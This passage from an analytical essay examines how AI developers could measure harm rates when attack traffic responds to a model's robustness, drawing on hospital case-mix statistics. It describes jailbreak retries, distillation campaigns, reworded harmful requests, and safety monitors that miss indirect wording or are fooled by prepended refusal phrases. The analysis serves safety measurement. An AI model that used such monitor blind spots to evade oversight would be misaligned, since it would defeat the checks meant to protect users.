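| Success rate per attacker | 65% | 18% |

The more robust model gets 40% more adversarial prompts from the same people. If each model also received 500,000 ordinary prompts, 1.8% of the more robust model's prompts would be adversarial, compared with 1.3% for the other model. Each adversarial prompt is five times less likely to succeed against the more robust model, but each attacker succeeds only 3.6 times less often, because attackers partly make up for their worse odds by trying more.

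Adjusting for the attack share would overstate the benefit of the robust model. At the weaker model's 10% success rate, the 9,146 attacks on the robust model would have produced about 915 harmful outputs. The robust model produced 183, for an observed-to-expected ratio of 0.2. But replacing the weaker model with the robust one would only have cut harmful outputs from 651 to 183, a ratio of 0.28. The adjustment treats the extra attempts as unrelated to the robust model, when its refusals caused them.

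The result depends heavily on how persistent attackers are. If each made only one attempt, both models would get 1,000 adversarial prompts. With up to 50 attempts each, the robust model would get about 31,800 prompts and the less robust one about 9,900, and 636 attackers would succeed on the robust model compared with 995 on the other. If nobody ever gave up, all 1,000 would eventually succeed on either model, so the extra robustness would delay harm without preventing any.

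It also depends on attackers stopping once they succeed. The lab with the 12,000 test requests sent far more traffic after finding something that worked. In the example, the weaker model gets more attack traffic than the robust one once successful attackers send an average of six further prompts each. At 100 each, the weaker model gets about 71,600 adversarial prompts and the robust one about 27,400. So retries probably matter most for attackers who want a single answer, and much less for those who want a steady supply.

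Real attempts aren't independent either. Attackers learn from refusals, which raises their chances on later tries, and some requests will fail no matter how often they ask. The example shows that robustness can raise the attack share, but its 40% is not an estimate for any actual model.

### Capability attracts abuse

A model that writes better code is more useful to everyone, including criminals. The distillation campaigns targeted Claude's most valuable skills, such as coding and using software tools. One criminal group tried and failed to reach a pre-release Claude model by more than a dozen routes. There is also a black market in stolen access to AI models, which would hardly exist if any model met buyers' needs.

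Developers tend to change a model's capability and robustness at the same time. If a new model is better at hacking and better at refusing to hack, its capability should attract attackers, while its refusals should put them off or make them retry. A comparison of attack shares before and after the release would not separate these effects.

Anthropic's report includes only one case of abuse, a distillation case, on Fable or the even more capable Mythos models. This is weak evidence that safeguards outweigh the attraction of capability, because the public had no access to Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, so most attackers could not have used them. Anthropic may also have missed some abuse of Fable, and it selected the cases for being notable or new.

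### Bans and the size of campaigns

Account bans are a safeguard that should lower the attack share by removing attackers, but how much they lower it depends on how easily the attackers come back. Alibaba, which Anthropic blames for the largest distillation campaign it has measured, had nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts in one pool. When Anthropic banned them, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool.

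Other abusers avoid having their own accounts. For a month, a French-speaking hacktivist used only access keys stolen from Anthropic's customers, and mixed the attack traffic with those customers' normal use. In data organised by account, that attacker would look like several legitimate businesses.

The campaigns Anthropic attributes to Chinese developers show how much traffic one actor can generate.

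| Developer | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Known fraudulent accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | Over 3,500 at the daily peak |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 5,380 in one ten-day episode |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | Not given |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 273 in one ten-day episode |
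| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 |

In February, Anthropic disclosed 16 million exchanges by three labs through 24,000 accounts (Miller, 2026, *Anthropic Identifies Illicit Campaigns Targeting Its AI Models*). Alibaba's campaign alone was more than nine times that size. The comparison is rough because the two disclosures may cover different lengths of time, and Anthropic may have become better at spotting these campaigns.

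At its peak, Alibaba sent nearly 3 million requests a day. On a service with 100 million other prompts a day, Alibaba alone would account for an attack share of about 3%. Its accounts would be a tiny share of users, because each sent around 850 requests a day.

Whether these prompts should count toward the attack share depends on which harms the developer is tracking. Many were programming tasks that would have seemed ordinary if anyone else had sent them. If the harm rate covers hateful content, for instance, a distillation campaign would lower it slightly by adding millions of harmless exchanges to the denominator.

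### Attacks that would have come anyway

Some changes in attack traffic follow political events and have little to do with the model. The request to ChatGPT for a campaign against Takaichi came after she publicly criticised the state of human rights in Inner Mongolia. Anthropic found several influence operations timed to elections, including one by Russian state media before Moldova's vote in September 2025.

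New tools can have the same effect. Several of the hacking operations in Anthropic's report used original or adapted versions of free software that lets an AI model run much of an attack by itself. Anyone can download this software, so its release could increase attacks on many models at once.

The attacks a model receives also depend on other companies' business plans. Most of Xiaomi's distillation traffic began just as a free trial of its own model was ending. Anthropic suspects that Xiaomi used the trial to collect conversations with developers, which it then replayed through Claude.

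Some campaigns also target the whole industry. After breaking into one AI vendor, a Russian-speaking criminal group attacked roughly thirty AI companies in about four days, making small changes to a method that had already worked. The group attacked the companies' systems and did not just prompt a chatbot, but the case shows how attacks can rise at many developers in the same week because of one actor.

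Even when an outside event triggers the attacks, a model's robustness may affect what happens next. An influence operation might start because of an election but end up using whichever model refuses least. A campaign that tries thirty targets will presumably spend longer on those where it makes progress. The first wave of attacks could therefore be independent of a model's robustness even if the second isn't.

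### Why Anthropic's bans rose eightfold

Ban counts are among the few figures on abuse that developers publish regularly, which makes them a tempting measure of attack traffic. Anthropic's first update on bans reported 1.1 million banned accounts for the second half of 2024 (Anthropic, 2025). The count fell to 690,000 in the August 2025 update (Anthropic, 2025), doubled in the January 2026 update (Anthropic, 2026), and reached 11.4 million in the July 2026 update (Anthropic, 2026).

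| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Overturned as a share of appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July to December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4% |
| January to June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 3% |
| July to December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3% |
| January to June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11% |

Anthropic hasn't broken these totals down by cause, so the reason for the jump isn't publicly known. The company's growth must explain part of it. Figures in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Customers It Flagged Accounted for 5% to 7% of Revenue* (2026) imply revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. Revenue was $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 and $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026. If fourth-quarter revenue was between those two amounts, revenue grew by a factor of 2.7 to 5.9 from the second half of 2025 to the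 first half of 2026, while bans grew by a factor of 7.9.

Revenue probably overstates the growth in accounts, since existing customers can spend more. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic's Claude Sees Record Subscriber Growth* (2026) cites card transactions suggesting that paid subscriptions more than doubled in 2026. That leaves much of the increase in bans unexplained, although neither figure includes free accounts, which may receive most of the bans.

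The stated grounds for enforcement also widened. The August 2025 update mentioned only violations of the Usage Policy, while the two 2026 updates add the terms of service and the rules on where Claude is available. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* extended those rules to companies controlled by owners in countries such as China, wherever the companies operate. Someone banned under these rules may never have sent an adversarial prompt. But the wider grounds already appeared in the January update, when the total was still 1.45 million, so the change in wording can't explain the jump unless Anthropic began enforcing those rules much more strictly in 2026.

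Anthropic's detection may well have improved. The September threat report says that Anthropic strengthened its classifiers for detecting distillation earlier in the year, and that it can require identity checks from suspicious accounts and ban those that fail. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) explains that specialised versions of Claude look for violations while people use the service. With a system like this, better detection leads to more bans even if users behave as before.

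The appeals also suggest that enforcement changed. The share of successful appeals tripled, which an increase in attackers alone would not obviously explain. Broader enforcement that banned more innocent users would explain it. A more generous appeals process would too, and only about 3.5% of the banned accounts appealed, so the evidence is suggestive at best.

Surprisingly few of the 11.4 million banned accounts belonged to the distillation campaigns. Alibaba's first pool and the accounts that Anthropic counted for Moonshot, Zhipu and Xiaomi total about 12,000, or 0.1%. Services that resell access to Claude in unsupported countries may account for many more, but Anthropic gives no total for them.

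Growth and tougher enforcement together seem the most likely explanation, though more abuse may also have contributed by an unknown amount. A developer that used ban counts to adjust its harm rate would be adjusting largely for its own decisions, which keep changing. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers*, reported in November that Anthropic had prohibited networks of fake websites designed to influence AI answers and dropped its blanket ban on personalised vote targeting. These changes could raise or lower future ban counts even if what people ask Claude to do stays the same.

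The figure in EconoTimes' headline is the share of revenue from customers whom Anthropic identified as breaking its rules, which was 5% to 7% in the first nine months of 2026. It looks more like a share of traffic because it has a denominator, but it includes breaches of commercial terms and counts everything those customers paid for, including their ordinary prompts.

### How far this is from a causal estimate

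The threat reports show that a model's performance has some effect on its attack share. At least one attacker changed models because of safeguards, and several sent more prompts because of refusals. These cases don't show whether the effect is large enough to matter for a harm rate covering millions of conversations.

An estimate would have to specify how much the attack share changes when the attack success rate falls by, for example, one percentage point. Neither company publishes the attack share, and their reports leave out most attackers, including those who went undetected and those who left after one refusal. Anthropic says its cases aren't typical, so counting how many of them involve leaving and how many involve retrying would be weak evidence of which reaction is more common.

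Comparing two models wouldn't isolate the effect of robustness on the attacks they receive, because the models also differ in capability, price and popularity. Comparing one model before and after an update has a similar problem, because elections, new tools and enforcement drives in the same months can also change the attacks.

A developer could better measure how often attackers retry or give up by strengthening a safeguard for a random half of accounts and counting the adversarial prompts from each half. Copying would be harder to measure, because someone in the less protected half could publish a jailbreak that worked, and people in both halves would then try it. An attacker with thousands of accounts would also soon notice that some of them got better answers, and move the work to those accounts.

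## Deciding which traffic features to adjust for

Without an estimate of how strongly a model's robustness affects its attack traffic, an analyst has to reason about each feature of the traffic separately. It helps to first choose whom to judge, then check whether that party could have influenced the feature, and only then decide how to handle it. These checks come from hospital statistics, and applying them to AI takes some judgement because a single user, unlike a patient, can use a script to add thousands of cases to the data.

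### Choosing whom to judge

A harm rate can measure the model alone, the model with its safeguards, or the developer. The model determines only its answers to the prompts that reach it. The safeguards include input and output filters, account bans and access limits. The developer also decides which products to sell, where to offer them and how quickly to fix a known weakness.

Suppose a developer fails to ban a thousand abusive accounts in May, and their owners send a large number of attacks in June. When evaluating the model alone, the extra attacks count as case mix, because a model can't close accounts. When evaluating the developer, or the model with its safeguards, they count as part of performance, and adjusting for them would excuse the failure to ban the accounts.

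Hospital statisticians also have to choose what to adjust for. A draft CMS measure of readmissions does not adjust for where patients came from or where they went after discharge, such as a nursing home, because both depend on how the health system is organised and may reflect the quality of its care. The NQF panel wanted it made explicit that an endorsement covers a measure only at the level where its developers tested it, such as a clinician, a hospital or a health plan. Likewise, a harm rate that works for comparing two models needs to be reassessed before anyone uses it to compare two companies.

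The choice of which features to adjust for can reverse the result. Suppose a model receives 800 crude attacks, which succeed 1% of the time, and 200 sophisticated attacks, which succeed 20% of the time. Together they produce 48 harmful outputs, a success rate of 4.8%. The developer then adds an input filter that stops 90% of the crude attacks and 10% of the sophisticated ones. Now 260 attacks reach the model, and about 37 succeed. The system produces almost a quarter fewer harmful outputs, but the success rate among attacks that reach the model has roughly tripled to 14%.

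A team judging the model alone should adjust for the mix of attacks that got through the filter, or it will conclude that an unchanged model got worse. It should not make this adjustment when judging the whole system, because the filter caused the change in the mix. If it did, the observed-to-expected ratio would be 1 and the filter would appear to have done nothing.

### Two tests of influence

The next step is to check whether the chosen party could have influenced the feature. To help judge this, one can adapt the clinical rule and ask whether the feature was fixed before the model's first reply, and whether it would be the same if another version of the model had answered.

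What a user writes after the first reply usually fails both tests. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) proposes simulating whole conversations, treating each new user message as a random draw whose probabilities depend on everything the user and the model have written so far. This dependence is a modelling choice, not a finding, but it is hard to see how else a conversation could work.

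The two questions can have different answers. An attacker may choose a technique before sending anything, so the technique passes the timing test, but they might have chosen a different one if they had known that another version would answer. They would probably still have wanted the forbidden output. The opposite happens when a script sends 50 copies of a prompt regardless of the replies. Forty-nine copies arrive after the first reply, so they fail the timing test, but any version would have received all 50.

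When the answers conflict, the question about another version matters more because it is about cause. But nobody can observe what a user would have sent to a version that never answered, so timing is often the only practical check.

The timing test also needs a sensible definition of a first message. After a refusal, many people open a new chat and try again, which turns every retry into a first message. Hospital data have a similar problem, because one stay can produce two bills. UM-KECC, the University of Michigan's kidney research centre, measures how often dialysis patients are admitted to hospital, and it merges insurance claims that overlap or fall within a day of each other so that such a stay counts once (*Report for the Standardized Hospitalization Ratio*, 2016). A developer could likewise merge chats in which one account pursues one goal, although an attacker with hundreds of accounts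 would defeat this.

### Verdicts on ten features

If a feature fails the tests, the analyst should not adjust for it, so that its effects stay in the harm rate. If it passes and affects harm for reasons unrelated to quality, the analyst can adjust for it. Some features pass but may also lead to worse treatment, as homelessness did in the clinics that skipped blood pressure checks. It is better to stratify by these features than to adjust the overall figure for them.

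The table applies these rules to a comparison of harm rates between two periods.

| Feature | Model alone | Model with safeguards | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | Stratify | Stratify | Stratify |
| Product | Adjust | Stratify | Leave alone |
| Account age | Adjust | Leave alone | Leave alone |
| Topic of the first message | Adjust | Adjust | Stratify |
| Attack in the first message | Adjust | Stratify | Stratify |
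| Escalation in later turns | Leave alone | Leave alone | Leave alone |
| Retries | Leave alone | Leave alone | Leave alone |
| Attack type | Stratify | Stratify | Stratify |
| Attacker skill | Adjust, if known beforehand | Adjust, if known beforehand | Stratify, if known beforehand |
| Membership of a known campaign | Stratify | Leave alone | Leave alone |

**Language** passes both tests easily, since a user would write in the same language to any version. But a developer may have done less safety work in some languages than in others. Suppose the harm rate is 10 per 100,000 in English and 40 in another language, and the other language's share of traffic grows from 5% to 20%. The overall rate rises from 11.5 to 16, and adjustment correctly shows that the model didn't change. But the adjusted rate also hides the fourfold gap between the languages. Reporting the separate rates, 10 and 40 in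 both periods, shows that neither got worse and that the gap remains.

**Product** means the application someone is using, such as a chat app or a programming tool. Users would be in the same product whichever model version answered, so product counts as case mix when judging the model. Products may have different filters, so separate rates for each are more informative about the system. The developer's rate should not be adjusted for product, because the developer chose to launch it. If a developer expands into a risky but useful market, the extra harm results from that decision. Counting it may seem harsh, but the developer can defend the decision by pointing to the benefits.

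**Account age** differs from a patient's age because bans affect it. Banned attackers who come back have new accounts. If new accounts have a high baseline harm rate, adjusting for account age raises the expected number of harms whenever attackers return, which gives the system credit for bans that didn't work. The adjustment is reasonable when evaluating the model alone, though account age is only a rough proxy for the intent to attack.

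**The topic of the first message** is the least controversial of the ten features. Users arrive wanting to discuss medicine or chemistry, and the model and its filters have little influence on that. Separate rates suit the developer better because its advertising and choice of products may influence what people ask about.

**An attack in the first message** is case mix for the model, at least within one conversation. For the other two parties, some attackers may be people they should have banned, and others may have come because of an election or a new hacking tool. Stratifying avoids having to guess how many attackers are of each kind. If the harm rate on attacks stays steady while the number of attacks triples, readers can see both, and the developer still has to explain the total.

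**Escalation in later turns** fails both tests, because a partial answer from the model invites a request for the rest. Adjusting for escalation would excuse a model for encouraging it. The drawback of not adjusting is that some attackers plan from the start to open with an innocent question and build up slowly, so their first messages look like ordinary traffic. If more of them arrive, the observed harms rise while the expected number barely moves, and an unchanged model looks worse. Medicare accepted a similar drawback when it ignored diagnoses that might have been complications.

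**Attacker skill** would be the same on any version, so in principle it is as good a case-mix factor as severity of illness, but it is hard to measure. If an analyst calls attackers skilled when they succeed, skilled attackers succeed 100% of the time by definition, and the expected number of harms always equals the observed number. The label would have to come from earlier evidence, such as the attacker's record against other companies' models, which developers will rarely have. Separate rates suit the developer better, because a more capable product may attract more capable attackers.

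**Membership of a known campaign** depends on whether investigators have found the campaign. *Benchmarking Strategies for Measuring the Quality of Healthcare* warns that hospitals differ in how fully they record their patients' conditions, and that how fully they do so can be correlated with patient outcomes. Campaign labels have the same flaw, since investigators may find a campaign because it got harmful output. If investigators get better at finding campaigns, more traffic carries the label, so the expected number of harms rises and the adjusted rate falls, even if nothing else has changed.

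A developer could also apply the label too broadly. The NQF panel considered diagnoses harder to game than procedures such as physical therapy. A label that a developer's own staff attach to its traffic after the fact seems closer to a procedure, and so easier to game. Stratifying is still useful for the model alone, because one large campaign can dominate a month's figures and readers may want to see figures for the rest of the traffic.

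### Why retries should not count as case mix

Adjusting for retries can overstate expected harm, even though an attacker who tries 50 times is plainly a harder case than one who tries once. Hospital readmissions raise a similar problem. *Predicting hospital mortality among frequently readmitted patients* (van den Bosch, Kelder and Wagner, 2011) covers 240,662 patients with 418,566 admissions to six Dutch hospitals over five years. The standard Dutch model predicted a risk of death for each admission separately and added the risks up. One patient with seven admissions in six months contributed 3.1 expected deaths, although a patient can die only once. At the same hospital, 174 patients each contributed more than one expected death, for a total of 232 expected deaths, compared with 75 observed.

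Hospitals that often readmitted the same patients therefore tended to look better, partly for administrative reasons. If one hospital diagnoses and treats a patient in a single admission and another uses two admissions, the second gets roughly twice the allowance for about the same risk. Similarly, an attacker who makes 30 attempts at a baseline success rate of 10% adds three to the expected number of harms, even if they want only one answer and will stop after getting it.

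van den Bosch and colleagues proposed adjusting for the number of admissions each patient had over the whole period. They showed that on a scale where 100 means as many deaths as expected, patients admitted only once scored 127 and those admitted more than 20 times scored 35. But part of that pattern is inevitable. A patient who dies during the first admission never has a second, so the group admitted once includes everyone who died the first time. When the researchers grouped admissions by whether they were a patient's first, second, third and so on, the scores were all between 90 and 99, close to the overall 93. The number of admissions is partly a result of the outcome, which makes it a poor thing to adjust for.

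Adjusting for the number of attempts each attacker made has the same problem. In the earlier comparison, a weaker and a more robust model each faced 1,000 attackers who stopped after a success or 10 attempts. Anyone who stopped before the tenth attempt had succeeded, whichever model they were attacking, so the expected and observed successes always match in those groups. After the adjustment, the models' success rates can differ only among attackers who reached a tenth attempt.

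| How the analyst treats retries | Expected successes | Observed successes | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts every attempt as a separate case | 915 | 183 | 0.20 |
| Adjusts for the number of attempts | 250 | 183 | 0.73 |
| Counts each attacker once | 651 | 183 | 0.28 |

Counting each attacker once gives the true reduction, and adjusting for the number of attempts hides most of it. But an analyst who could identify scripts that always send 50 copies could safely adjust for their number of attempts, because it doesn't depend on the replies.

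### Adjusting too finely

Adjusting for attack type can do more damage than adjusting for any other feature. Suppose 100,000 attack prompts arrive in one month, all of known types that succeed 1% of the time, and produce 1,000 harmful outputs. The next month, another 100,000 arrive, but 20% are of a new type that succeeds 40% of the time.

| Second month | Prompts | Harmful outputs | Expected, adjusted for being an attack | Expected, adjusted for attack type |
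|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known types | 80,000 | 800 | 800 | 800 |
| New type | 20,000 | 8,000 | 200 | 8,000 |
| All attacks | 100,000 | 8,800 | 1,000 | 8,800 |
| Observed-to-expected ratio | | | 8.8 | 1 |

The ratio is 8.8 if the analyst adjusts only for whether a prompt is an attack. If the analyst adjusts for type and estimates the new type's expected rate from the same month's data, the ratio drops to 1, and the month looks normal even though the model gave harmful answers to 8,000 prompts of a kind it could not handle.

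Using only broad labels also has a serious problem. To measure how much the exact wording of a request matters, Angell and colleagues took 309 harmful requests from a standard test, had the language model Grok-3 reword each one 25 times in ways not meant to trick the models, and estimated how likely several models were to give a harmful answer to each version.

Such probabilities can be tiny, so counting harmful answers directly would take an enormous number of samples. The researchers instead altered each model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, sampled from the altered model, and corrected for the alteration. With k sampled answers, the estimate is

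(1/k) × Σ [p(x)/q(x)] × h(x),

where p(x) and q(x) are the probabilities that the original and altered models assign to the answer x, and h(x) is 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 otherwise. If the altered model gives some harmful answer 1,000 times as often as the original does, each occurrence counts as a thousandth. Estimates from 1,000 samples generally agreed with direct counts from 10,000.

Rewording a request often changed the probability of harm by several orders of magnitude. For one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimate rose from about one in a million to 19% for Microsoft's Phi-4, and from 0.02% to 45% for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B. The higher figures come from the most harmful of 25 rewordings, so these increases show the range rather than a typical change. The models are also far smaller than the leading commercial ones, which may be more consistent.

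A single label such as "attack" could cover prompts with very different risks. Suppose 99% of attacks use wordings that succeed 0.1% of the time, and 1% use a wording that succeeds 19% of the time. Then 100,000 attacks produce 289 harmful outputs. If that last wording's share rises to 5% of attacks, the total rises to 1,045. Adjusting only for whether a prompt is an attack would leave the harm rate 3.6 times as high, although the model is the same.

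Labels can also be inconsistent. *Index Blood Tests and National Early Warning Scores within 24 Hours* describes two identical unconscious stroke patients, one labelled "stroke" and the other "syncope", or fainting. Adjusting for the label then makes the comparison worse. The study's model used blood test results, which don't depend on a doctor's choice of words. Two graders could similarly assign the same prompt to different attack types, and this will happen more often the more finely the types are divided.

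The source of the expected rate matters more than how fine the labels are. In the first example, the 40% came from the same month the analyst was judging. It is safer to take every expected rate from an earlier period and to give any type with no history the general rate for attacks. The new type then gets 200 expected harms instead of 8,000, and the ratio is 8.8 again. That ratio shows that something went badly wrong, but not whether the model got worse or the attackers got better. If last month's model would also have failed 40% of the time on the new type, the weakness already existed. The table's recommendation is therefore to stratify by attack type, so that the 40% is visible whatever its cause.

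The same study also gives a reason to be careful about adjusting for retries. Its researchers sent 313 harmful requests to five models, without any jailbreak. When each model gave only its most likely reply, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. After 10,000 random samples per request, Llama had given at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of the requests and Qwen to 63.9%. Two models that look equally safe on one attempt can therefore differ after repeated attempts, and adjusting for repetition as a traffic feature would remove some of that difference.

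### When yesterday's answers shape today's first messages

A user's first message in a conversation can depend heavily on the model's answers in earlier ones. One lab tried more than 12,000 test requests on Claude, then based a larger attack on the few that worked. Each prompt in that attack could have been the first message of a new conversation. The timing test would then treat the whole attack as case mix, even though the model's earlier answers had determined its form.

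Hospitals have this problem with readmitted patients. The Medicare rule that Triche and colleagues describe counts anything from the previous year's claims as pre-existing. If a patient catches an infection in hospital in March and is readmitted in June, the infection can therefore be counted as case mix, even if the same hospital caused it.

One remedy is to adjust for features measured earlier. Part of UM-KECC's adjustment uses illnesses that doctors recorded when a patient began treatment for kidney failure, so later dialysis can't have caused them. The AI equivalent would be the first message a user ever sent. But dialysis providers pressed for the measure to include current illnesses too, because patients' health changes over the years. A user's first message is likely to go out of date much sooner. The model can also influence that message indirectly, since new users can copy attacks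 that others have already tested on it.

Another approach is to judge each feature's cause directly. When UM-KECC added current illnesses in 2015, it took them from the previous calendar year's claims. That satisfied the timing rule, but the same dialysis centre might have been treating the patient throughout that year. An expert panel therefore scored 242 diagnoses on how likely they were to result from dialysis care, and kept the 210 that at least half its members rated unlikely or very unlikely. Those 210 include severe malnutrition and gangrene, and another panel might have chosen differently. A panel could score traffic features in the same way, preferably with members from outside the company. Its judgments would be opinions, but they would be recorded before anyone saw the results.

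A third remedy is to treat later attacks as an outcome. CMS's draft readmission measure counts all unplanned readmissions within 30 days, whatever their stated cause, partly because there is no reliable way to tell which resulted from the first stay. A developer can't reliably tell which later attacks resulted from earlier successful ones either, so if it is judging itself, it can count them all.

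The objection is weak when two versions serve randomly chosen halves of the traffic in the same week, because both inherit much the same attackers from their predecessor. It is also weak just after a new version replaces an old one, because attackers haven't yet learned the new version's weaknesses. UM-KECC has a rule with a similar effect, which doesn't count a patient's hospital stays for a new dialysis centre until the patient has been there for 60 days. The stated purpose is to exclude people on temporary dialysis, but the delay also keeps a centre from being held responsible for what happened just before the patient arrived. For AI versions, the delay would have to be much shorter, because attackers can test thousands of prompts.

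The objection is much stronger when an analyst follows one version over many months, because the version's past behavior increasingly affects which prompts it receives. It is strongest for a developer, which is responsible for its earlier models as well as its current one.

### Freezing the mix at a baseline

One option is to use the mix of traffic from a baseline period, such as the month before a model's release, because the model can't have influenced it. This can mean two quite different calculations.

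In the earlier case, a slightly weaker update led attackers to triple their share of traffic, and the harm rate rose from 29.9 to 84.7 per 100,000. One way to freeze the mix is to apply the new attack success rate, 2.5%, to the old traffic, which gives 34.9 per 100,000, or 17% above the baseline. The other way is to compare the 84.7 that occurred with the 29.9 expected from the old traffic at the old rates, which gives a ratio of 2.8.

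The 17% figure excludes all harm from the extra attacks, including any that the update attracted. The 2.8 figure is the same as the unadjusted comparison and includes all of that harm, even if the attackers came because of an election. An analyst who freezes the mix can therefore count all of the extra attacks or none of them, but can't tell how many the model caused.

Applying new rates to old traffic is still a good way to judge the model alone, because it judges every version on the same mix of prompts. Ordinary observed-to-expected ratios don't do this. Suppose a model's success rate on attacks is 4%, twice the baseline, and its rate on ordinary prompts is unchanged. Its ratio is 1.67 in a month when 1% of prompts are attacks and 1.86 when 3% are, even though the model behaves the same in both. *Quantifying the Potential Bias when Directly Comparing Standardised Mortality Ratios* examined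 this effect in units for very premature babies. Five pairs of units had ratios that differed by more than 20%, even though the units in each pair admitted similar babies.

However, a frozen mix gives no weight to categories of traffic that were absent from the baseline month. If the analyst treats each attack type as a separate category, the new type in the example gets a weight of zero. The known types still succeed 1% of the time, so the adjusted rate again leaves out the 8,000 harmful outputs. To avoid this, the analyst has to keep the broad category of attacks in the frozen mix and count new types within it.

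Baselines also go out of date. *Case-mix and the use of control charts in monitoring mortality rates* notes that adjustment may mislead when the relationship between a risk factor and the outcome changes over time. The NQF panel wanted developers of hospital measures to update their estimates periodically, so that the allowance for treating many disadvantaged patients would shrink as those patients' care improved.

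That works because a national estimate covers thousands of hospitals, so one hospital's decline hardly affects it. An AI developer that updates its expected rates from its own traffic lacks this protection. If it updated them after the month with the new attack type, the expected number of harms for another such month would be 8,800, and a model that kept failing at the same rate would score 1. A developer can add new attack types to the baseline as they appear, but it should keep the old success rates until it has fixed the weakness.

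## Measuring the attack share independently of the model's answers

Every calculation so far has assumed that someone knows which prompts are attacks. The analyst has to label them from the prompt alone, without using the model's reply. A refusal or a harmful answer often means that the user asked for something forbidden, but if the reply helps to decide the label, the attack share depends partly on the model's robustness. Adjusting for that share then removes some of the effect the analyst wants to measure.

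### How labels based on replies go wrong

Suppose a million prompts include 10,000 attacks, and an update raises the attack success rate from 2% to 6%. Attacks then produce 600 harmful outputs instead of 200.

If the analyst counts a prompt as an attack when the reply is harmful, the number of attacks appears to triple from 200 to 600. All of them succeed by definition, so the expected number of harms triples too, and the observed-to-expected ratio stays at 1. If the analyst counts refused prompts instead, attacks appear to fall from 9,800 to 9,400, and the 400 extra harmful outputs are counted as ordinary traffic. The same attackers are succeeding more often, but this method makes it look as if some of them have left and the model has become worse for everyone else.

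Some detectors use the model's replies to identify attacks. Piet and colleagues built a monitor that discards any prompt whose reply wasn't harmful, then tests whether the suspected jailbreak also works with ten other harmful requests. It caught 95.9% of the jailbreaks that had produced harmful output, but only 81.5% of all attempts. This suits its purpose of finding new jailbreaks that work, but it would report no attacks on a model that resisted all of them.

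Classifiers that read replies can also react to superficial wording. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026) tested seven guard models, which are classifiers that screen AI conversations for harm. Adding a refusal phrase to the start of harmful replies made all seven change some verdicts to unharmful. One of the training sets the paper audited had no harmful replies that included a refusal, so a classifier trained on it could easily learn that refusals are always safe.

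### Why a flag rate is not an attack share

Developers sometimes publish how much traffic their safeguards flag, which can look like an attack share. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes an Anthropic system that screens for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A classifier monitors the model's internal activations as it replies and passes suspicious exchanges to a second stage that uses more compute. From 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, Anthropic tried the system in a shadow deployment, a trial on real traffic that normally doesn't affect users. The first stage passed on about 5.5% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's traffic, and the full system flagged 0.05% for refusal.

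Neither figure measures the attack share. Both stages take the reply into account, so they may not flag an attack that Claude refuses by itself. Neither counts attacks on other subjects, such as fraud. The 5.5% is high by design, because a false alarm at the first stage only leads to a second check. That stage passed on about 110 exchanges for each one the system finally flagged. Even the 0.05% includes an unknown number of innocent requests, so the true attack share could be lower.

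The share of production traffic that the system flagged fell from 0.38% in an earlier version to 0.05%. Cunningham and colleagues treat this drop as an improvement in the classifier, which refuses fewer harmless requests. Someone who used the flag rate as the attack share would instead conclude that attacks had fallen by 87%.

### Classifiers that read only the prompt

A classifier that sees only the prompt gives it the same score whichever model answers, which makes comparisons between models fairer. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) used 777,453 public conversations with 25 models, all labelled by the same moderation classifier, so differences between the models could not come from using different classifiers.

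But prompt-only classifiers can miss the attacks that are most likely to succeed. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) compared indirect, direct and blunt versions of 647 harmful requests, keeping the intent the same. Google's Gemma-4-31B answered 12 of the blunt requests and 340 of the indirect ones at least once in eight tries. Llama Guard 3, a prompt classifier from Meta, flagged 94% of the blunt requests and only 15% of the indirect ones. If attackers switched from blunt to indirect wording, the classifier would report 84% fewer attacks, even though far more would succeed.

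This also distorts the attack success rate. Among the indirect requests, Llama Guard 3 flagged 26% of those that Gemma refused but only 4% of those it answered. Gemma answered 53% of all indirect requests but only about 15% of the flagged ones, so an analyst who measured success only on flagged attacks would greatly overestimate Gemma's robustness. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, the best of the four prompt classifiers, flagged 63% of the refused requests and 55% of the answered ones, which would give a much more accurate success rate of 49%.

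Combining classifiers barely helped, because they tended to miss the same requests. But after Karne trained another classifier on harmful and harmless requests at every level of bluntness, it detected 89% of the requests Gemma answered, up from 24%.

Another option is to read the model's activations before it replies. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour* (Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar, 2026) tested whether such monitors detect harm in the request or just that the model is about to refuse. The study ran 15 models on the same prompts and looked at cases where one model refused and another answered. If a monitor detects only harm in the request, its scores shouldn't follow the refusals of the particular model it reads. The study measured this with a statistic that is 0 for any score shared by all models and about 0.45 for a model's own probability of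 opening with a refusal.

The Latent Guard monitor scored 0.04 when it read the activations at the end of the user's instruction, and 0.23 when it read them just before the reply. At the same false-alarm rate as the models' own refusals, the later reading caught 44% of harmful prompts, compared with 23% for the earlier reading and 32% for the refusals. So a team that chooses a detector only for accuracy might pick one that partly copies the model's decision to refuse. Llama Guard 3 caught 40% without access to the model, which makes it a better choice for measuring the attack share.

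Text classifiers score exactly 0 on this test because they take no input from the model. Their labels are therefore independent of any one model's decisions, but not of the features that make models in general likely to treat a prompt as suspicious. Karne's results show that this is a serious limitation, since blunt wording makes the classifier more likely to flag a prompt and the model more likely to refuse it.

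### Human review and account investigations

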